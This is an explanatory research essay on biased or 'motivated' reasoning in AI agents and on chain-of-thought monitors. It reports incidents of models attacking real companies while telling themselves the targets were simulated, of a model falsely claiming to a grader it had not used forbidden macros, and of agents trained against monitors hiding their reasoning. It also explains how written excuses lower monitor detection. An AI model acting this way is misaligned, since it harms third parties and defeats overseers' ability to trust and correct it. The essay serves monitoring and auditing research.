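Woodward and Rogoyski, two University of Surrey academics who work on cyber security and AI, object to describing models in these terms at all. In *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions*, they criticize Anthropic's August statement for using the term "motivated reasoning" and calling a model "willing" to cause harm. They call this "the language of intent" and consider it potentially misleading or alarming. They argue that the machine did what training had optimized it to do once its usual route was blocked, without wanting anything.

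Anthropic found flawed training environments, and METR found that 30–40% of the tasks in an OpenAI benchmark were impossible without unsanctioned methods. People built those incentives, so talking about what the model wanted can draw attention away from the people who set its tasks.

The objection is right about some of the vocabulary. "Motivated" can suggest that a model knows the truth and prefers not to face it, which the evidence does not establish. The autoencoder's descriptions make this problem worse because its verbalizer learned to write from human text. In one description, Mythos 5 justifies further attacks "with a clean conscience". The phrase shows how a language model describes such a passage, but it is not evidence that Mythos 5 has a conscience.

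The definition given earlier requires only that the interpretation of the evidence depends on which conclusion is useful, so it can apply without any intent. A thermostat, which has no intentions, would be biased in the same sense if it read low whenever a low reading turned the heating on. Anthropic likewise defined the fault in August by how the models interpreted evidence, and its later term, "biased reasoning", does not include the word "motivated".

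Woodward and Rogoyski's explanation also leaves open whether the model misread the evidence, ignored it, or understood it and lied. Training could produce any of these behaviors, each could lead to an attack on the same company, and "it did what it was optimized to do" would be equally true of all three. Developers need to know which kind of model they have, because better evidence might stop an honest but mistaken model but not an indifferent one. The claim that the model did "exactly" what training optimized is also stronger than the evidence supports, since Anthropic found no single cause of the bias in its training records.

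### Self-deception, concealment or inconsistency

A model's activations and text could disagree for at least three reasons. In concealment, the model represents its surroundings as real but writes something else for a reader. In self-deception, it has the information that they are real, but because the opposite conclusion is useful, that information doesn't have the effect it should. In inconsistency, different parts of the computation produce different answers for reasons unrelated to the task.

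In an earlier audit, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line declaring that it had not. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions of the model's activations referred to a grader and presented the added line as a way to mislead that grader.

Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading in the incident. The model was more open in supposedly private notes, which is some evidence of concealment. Anthropic had also earlier found that some of its training runs accidentally rewarded or penalized the content of reasoning traces. It normally avoids this because it could teach models to hide their reasoning. Neither fact shows that Mythos 5 was hiding a settled view that its target was real.

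The timing of a signal can help researchers interpret it. In another audit, Opus 4.6 worked out a sum as 491, then received 492 from a rigged calculator. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. For Mythos 5, a "real" signal that persisted through hundreds of actions would fit concealment better than one that appeared when a realistic page loaded and then disappeared. The total of 44 actions does not show which pattern occurred.

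Plain inconsistency is hard to rule out as an explanation. Anthropic argues that because Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers under questioning, at least one of them cannot be an honest report of its beliefs. That follows only if the model held the same belief throughout. If it forms a new judgement each time someone asks, it could honestly answer "5%" and then "1%". The shift in its answers in a convenient direction is still behavioural evidence against inconsistency alone, but the internal measurements add little to it.

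Researchers could separate the explanations by applying the tools during a reversal test, which uses the same web pages in two tasks that call for opposite conclusions. If the model is merely inconsistent, the gap between activations and text should be about the same in both tasks. If it is concealing its view or deceiving itself, the text should favour whichever answer is useful, while the activations keep some trace of the other answer. Changing who will supposedly read the reasoning would then help to distinguish concealment from self-deception, since a model that is hiding its view from readers has less reason to do so when it expects none.

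## Monitors that read the reasoning

Developers run too many agents to study each one as closely as Anthropic studied its incidents, so they use monitors to pick out the runs that need attention. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Unlike the probes Mirtaheri and Belkin tested, a monitor that reads text needs no access to a model's activations. But the text it reads often includes the model's argument for what it is about to do.

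### Why an excuse is harder to flag than a plan

OpenAI lists biased reasoning, deception and reward hacking as misbehaviour a monitor may look for, but some of these leave clearer evidence than others. An agent that writes "Let's hack" before tampering with a test has described its own misconduct, and honest agents have almost no reason to write those words. The remark "this is only a simulation" is weaker evidence of biased reasoning, because many of the systems agents work on are simulations and honest agents often say so.

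Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 1 run in 1,000 contains a serious violation. If an openly stated plan appears in 40% of those runs and 0.1% of harmless ones, finding one raises the chance of a violation from 0.1% to about 29%. If the claim about a simulation appears in 70% of runs with a violation and 50% of harmless ones, finding it raises the chance only to 0.14%. A monitor that flagged every such claim would flag about half of all runs.

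An excuse in the trace can also make the monitor less suspicious of the model's actions. Uploading a malicious package is an attack if the registry is real, but may be acceptable if the registry is a practice copy. The monitor has to work out which it is, and the trace already contains an answer and reasons for it. Checking for lies does not help much, because a model that has misread the evidence may be reporting its reasoning accurately.

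### Three incidents, with and without the reasoning

Anthropic tested part of its offline monitoring, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcripts with instructions on what to flag, and a second stage filtered the results. The system mainly targets catastrophic sabotage, but Anthropic also relies on it to catch unusually reckless actions.

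| Model in the incident | Target as described in the trace | Monitor with the reasoning | Monitor without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Flagged about 1% of actions, and would probably have missed the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Not reported |
| Internal research model | Simulated, then a real company | Would have caught the incident | Would probably have missed it |

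If the monitor had not seen the reasoning, it would have caught Mythos 5 but missed the research model. It caught the research model only because the model noticed the harm it had done and wrote it down. Anthropic suggests that the commands and their results alone may not have shown that anyone was harmed.

Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the activity was allowed. The user's prompt had also called the environment a simulation, but the monitor still saw the user's messages after the researchers removed the reasoning, so the prompt cannot explain the difference between the two rates.

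In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained models mostly fooled a small judge. Opus 4.8 is far more capable than that judge, so using a stronger monitor does not fully solve the problem. Opus 4.8 may also have been a poor choice of monitor, since it rarely acknowledged that the systems were real when Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript. Mythos 5.1 usually did acknowledge this, so a monitor built on it might have been less likely to accept the excuse.

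The 50% rate without the reasoning is less impressive than it looks, because Anthropic does not report how often the same monitor flags harmless runs. Capture-the-flag exercises involve attacking computers, so a monitor that sees only commands might flag half the actions even in a run that never left the practice network. Testing the monitor on such runs would show whether it distinguishes attacks on real victims from practice attacks.

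Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which stop people from using its public models for attacks, have this limitation. They would have blocked all three incidents, but they reacted to the opening instructions and did not detect any bias. They flagged over 40% of turns in each transcript, many of them before the model had reached the public internet.

In its automatic mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, uses a classifier to check proposed actions before they run. The classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise and the classifier has instructions not to block those. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic reports that its newer live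 monitors, built to detect sandbox escapes, catch this behaviour reliably.

### When reading the reasoning helps

In March 2025, OpenAI reported that a monitor looking for reward hacking was "far more effective" when it could read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Its researchers noted that a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code might be very hard to find from the code alone, but easy to suspect if the agent kept writing "Let's hack". According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a weaker model could monitor a stronger one this way. However, when developers trained agents heavily against the monitor's verdicts, the agents kept cheating, but their reasoning looked innocent.

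This result is consistent with the Mythos 5 finding. OpenAI's agents stated their intentions openly, but their actions alone could look like normal programming. Mythos 5's actions looked dangerous, and it wrote reasoning that explained the danger away. Reading the reasoning therefore helps most when the actions are ambiguous and the trace is candid, but it can do harm when the actions are suspicious and the trace contains an excuse.

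An average can hide cases where reading the reasoning makes a monitor worse. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) asks developers to report "uplift", which is how much better a monitor performs with the reasoning than with the actions alone. Suppose agents openly state their plans in 90% of bad runs and make excuses in the other 10%. Adding the reasoning raises the monitor's catch rate from 40% to 90% on the open plans but lowers it from 50% to 1% on the excuses. The overall catch rate still rises from 41% to about 81%.

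with the reasoning: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 1% = 81%

without the reasoning: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 50% = 41%

Reading the reasoning improves the monitor's performance by 40 percentage points overall, but makes it almost useless when the reasoning contains excuses. Developers who want to know about motivated reasoning would have to report those cases separately.

In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reported for Science News on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) measured such a failure in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*. They gave seven reasoning models four types of task and added a detail that should not have affected the answer, such as that a poem's author was vegan. The user either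 mentioned the detail in passing or told the model to act on it and hide having done so.

The monitor was told which detail to look for. When the model had been instructed to hide the detail's influence, the monitor caught 60–94% of the answers that the detail had changed, because those instructions tended to appear in the trace. When the user had only mentioned the detail, the rate was 41 to 46 percentage points lower on two types of task, 11 points lower on a third, and about the same on the fourth.

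Detection improved when a model had to combine several scattered facts before the detail could affect its choice, rising from 12% to 51% on everyday decisions. A belief such as "the tests will not check" rarely takes that much reasoning. The study also concerns influences that are missing from the trace, whereas Mythos 5 wrote its excuses down, so a monitor has the separate problems of detecting missing influences and recognizing written excuses.

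Reading traces is still useful. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a monitor that read only the final answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged a misleading hint. In 11.8% of the cases where the hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

The reasoning may also be becoming less informative. In March 2026, OpenAI called models' reasoning generally interpretable and easy to monitor. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网,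 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in AISI's tests GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems without writing out any working. The problems would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for those earlier models could solve this way. A model that can reason this much without writing could also weigh up a convenient conclusion without leaving a record.

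### Using both readings

Judging each case with and without the reasoning, as suggested earlier for small monitors, would probably have caught all three incidents. The actions alone would have exposed Mythos 5, and the reasoning would have exposed the other two models. A developer would have to escalate a run if either judgment flagged it, since requiring both would have missed Mythos 5 and the research model.

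Flagging a run when either check flags it causes more false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs when it sees the reasoning and 3% when it doesn't, the combination will wrongly flag between 3% and 4%. For every 100,000 harmless runs, people or larger models would have to review up to 4,000 cases instead of 1,000.

Developers also need to know how many excuses the monitor misses. AISI tested a monitor that detects cheating on examples that people had found by hand, and still treated its counts as lower bounds. A similar test set for motivated reasoning should include cases that people found through the resulting damage, because cases found only by noticing a bad argument would be limited to excuses that are easy to recognise.

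### Judging a single trace

A flag means only that a run deserves a closer look. For example, the sorting agent from the start wrote that calling the forbidden built-in routine was acceptable because the tests check only the function's output. A reviewer should judge its factual claim about the tests separately from its claim that the call was allowed.

The reviewer begins by listing what the agent had seen before it wrote the sentence, whether or not the trace mentions it:

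- the programmer's instruction not to use the built-in routine
- the test file, which compares the function's output with correctly sorted lists
- a project guide, which says that a colleague reads every change before accepting it
- error messages from three failed attempts

This takes reading time, perhaps ten minutes here but days for a run of 1,900 actions. The list can mislead if the reviewer already knows how the run ended and picks out the clues that should have prevented it, so someone who does not know the ending could write it. The list should leave out files that the agent never opened, or the reviewer will mistake the agent's ignorance for bias.

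### A reader with no stake

Next, the reviewer gives a fresh copy of the model the same background, including the programmer's instruction. Its task is one that neither conclusion would help to finish, such as describing how the project checks its code. For each item, the copy answers whether the tests would detect a call to the built-in routine, and whether the rule applies if they would not. Including the background avoids the main weakness of Anthropic's comparison, in which the fresh copies were not given the original prompt.

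Asking both questions 20 times for each of the four items takes little compute, since it produces only 160 short responses. If the copies' answers match the agent's claim about the tests but state that the rule still applies, the agent's claim about permission needs explaining. If their answers match both claims, the agent may still be wrong, because copies of one model share its misconceptions.

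The wording of the questions also matters. Anthropic found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different response than "Are you connected to the real internet?" The reviewer should try several wordings and also show some copies the whole list at once, because a clue can mean little on its own.

### Reversing what is convenient

The reversal test, which keeps the evidence the same and changes which conclusion lets the agent finish, needs a separate version for each claim. For the claim about the tests, the programmer could ask the agent to make sure the tests catch any use of the built-in routine, and to add a check if they do not. Concluding that the tests already check for it would then save the agent work. For the claim about permission, the agent could review a colleague's function and be told to stop once it finds one violation of the rule. The only possible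 violation would be a call to the built-in routine that the tests would miss, so deciding that the rule does not cover such calls would leave the agent with nothing to report.

This step is the most informative, but it is also among those that take the most runs and labor. Suppose the agent gives the convenient answer in 90% of runs of the original task and 70% of runs of the reversed one. With ten runs of each, the standard error of the 20-point gap is about 17 points, so chance could easily explain it. With a hundred runs of each, it is about 5.5 points. Someone also has to write the reversed tasks, and small flaws in them can produce or hide a gap. For example, asking the agent to make sure that the tests catch something hints that they may not, which would make a bias harder to see. A model may also judge a colleague's code more strictly than its own, so some versions of the task should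 present the function as the model's own earlier draft.

Even a clean result shows only how the model tends to reason in this situation. It is evidence for or against a motive in the original run, but it cannot prove that a motive influenced that run.

### Changing the evidence

The reviewer can also restart the original run from just before the agent used the shortcut, with one thing changed, and count how often the agent still uses the shortcut. Restarts without the change provide the baseline.

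| Change | If the agent uses the shortcut much less often | If it uses the shortcut about as often |
|---|---|---|
| The test file now also searches for the built-in routine | The chance of detection affected the action | The belief about the tests mattered little |
| The instruction now says that the rule applies even where no test checks | The agent had been relying on an unclear rule | Unclear wording was not the reason |
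| The agent's sentence about the tests is gone | The sentence helped to cause the action | The agent had probably settled on the shortcut already |

Each row needs perhaps 50 restarts, and the reviewer has to restore the project's files to their state at the restart point. If that is impossible, another model can simulate the results of the agent's commands, as a Claude model did for Anthropic, but the simulated results may be unrealistic. The restarted agent also sees everything it wrote earlier, and Anthropic warns that some of the misbehaviour in its restarts may have continued what was already in the transcript.

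An edit placed right before the decision, where reminders to Mythos 5 also worked best, can look more effective than it is. The reviewer should therefore change the instruction or the test file where the agent originally read it. Even then, a change in behaviour does not by itself reveal a motive, because an agent that honestly believed the programmer cared only about passing the tests would also drop the shortcut once the instruction ruled that out.

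### Asking who gave permission

Finally, the reviewer pauses a copy of the run and asks whether the agent may use the built-in routine. If the agent says yes, the reviewer asks who allowed it and which words cover this case. The agent cannot name anyone, because the programmer forbade the routine. This check takes two questions and costs a few cents, so a reviewer with little time might start with it.

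This step is also the easiest to misread, because the second question is as leading as the one Anthropic put to Opus 4.7. As a control, the reviewer can ask the same questions in a version where the programmer wrote that the built-in routine is acceptable if other attempts fail. If copies of the model quote this line and stand by their answer, that shows the model does not simply give way to pressure. The reviewer can also ask the programmer whether they mind the shortcut. If they do not, the violation is less serious, but the agent did not know that when it wrote the sentence.

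Suppose the fresh copies agree that the tests check only the output, and the agent says the same in 94% of runs when that is convenient and 91% when it is not. Suppose also that the agent says the rule does not cover unchecked calls in 60% of runs when the rule blocks its own work, but in only 8% when it needs a violation to report. The fresh copies almost always say that the rule applies, and the agent cannot name anyone who lifted it. The reviewer should then conclude that the agent was right about the tests, but that its argument about permission was probably motivated.
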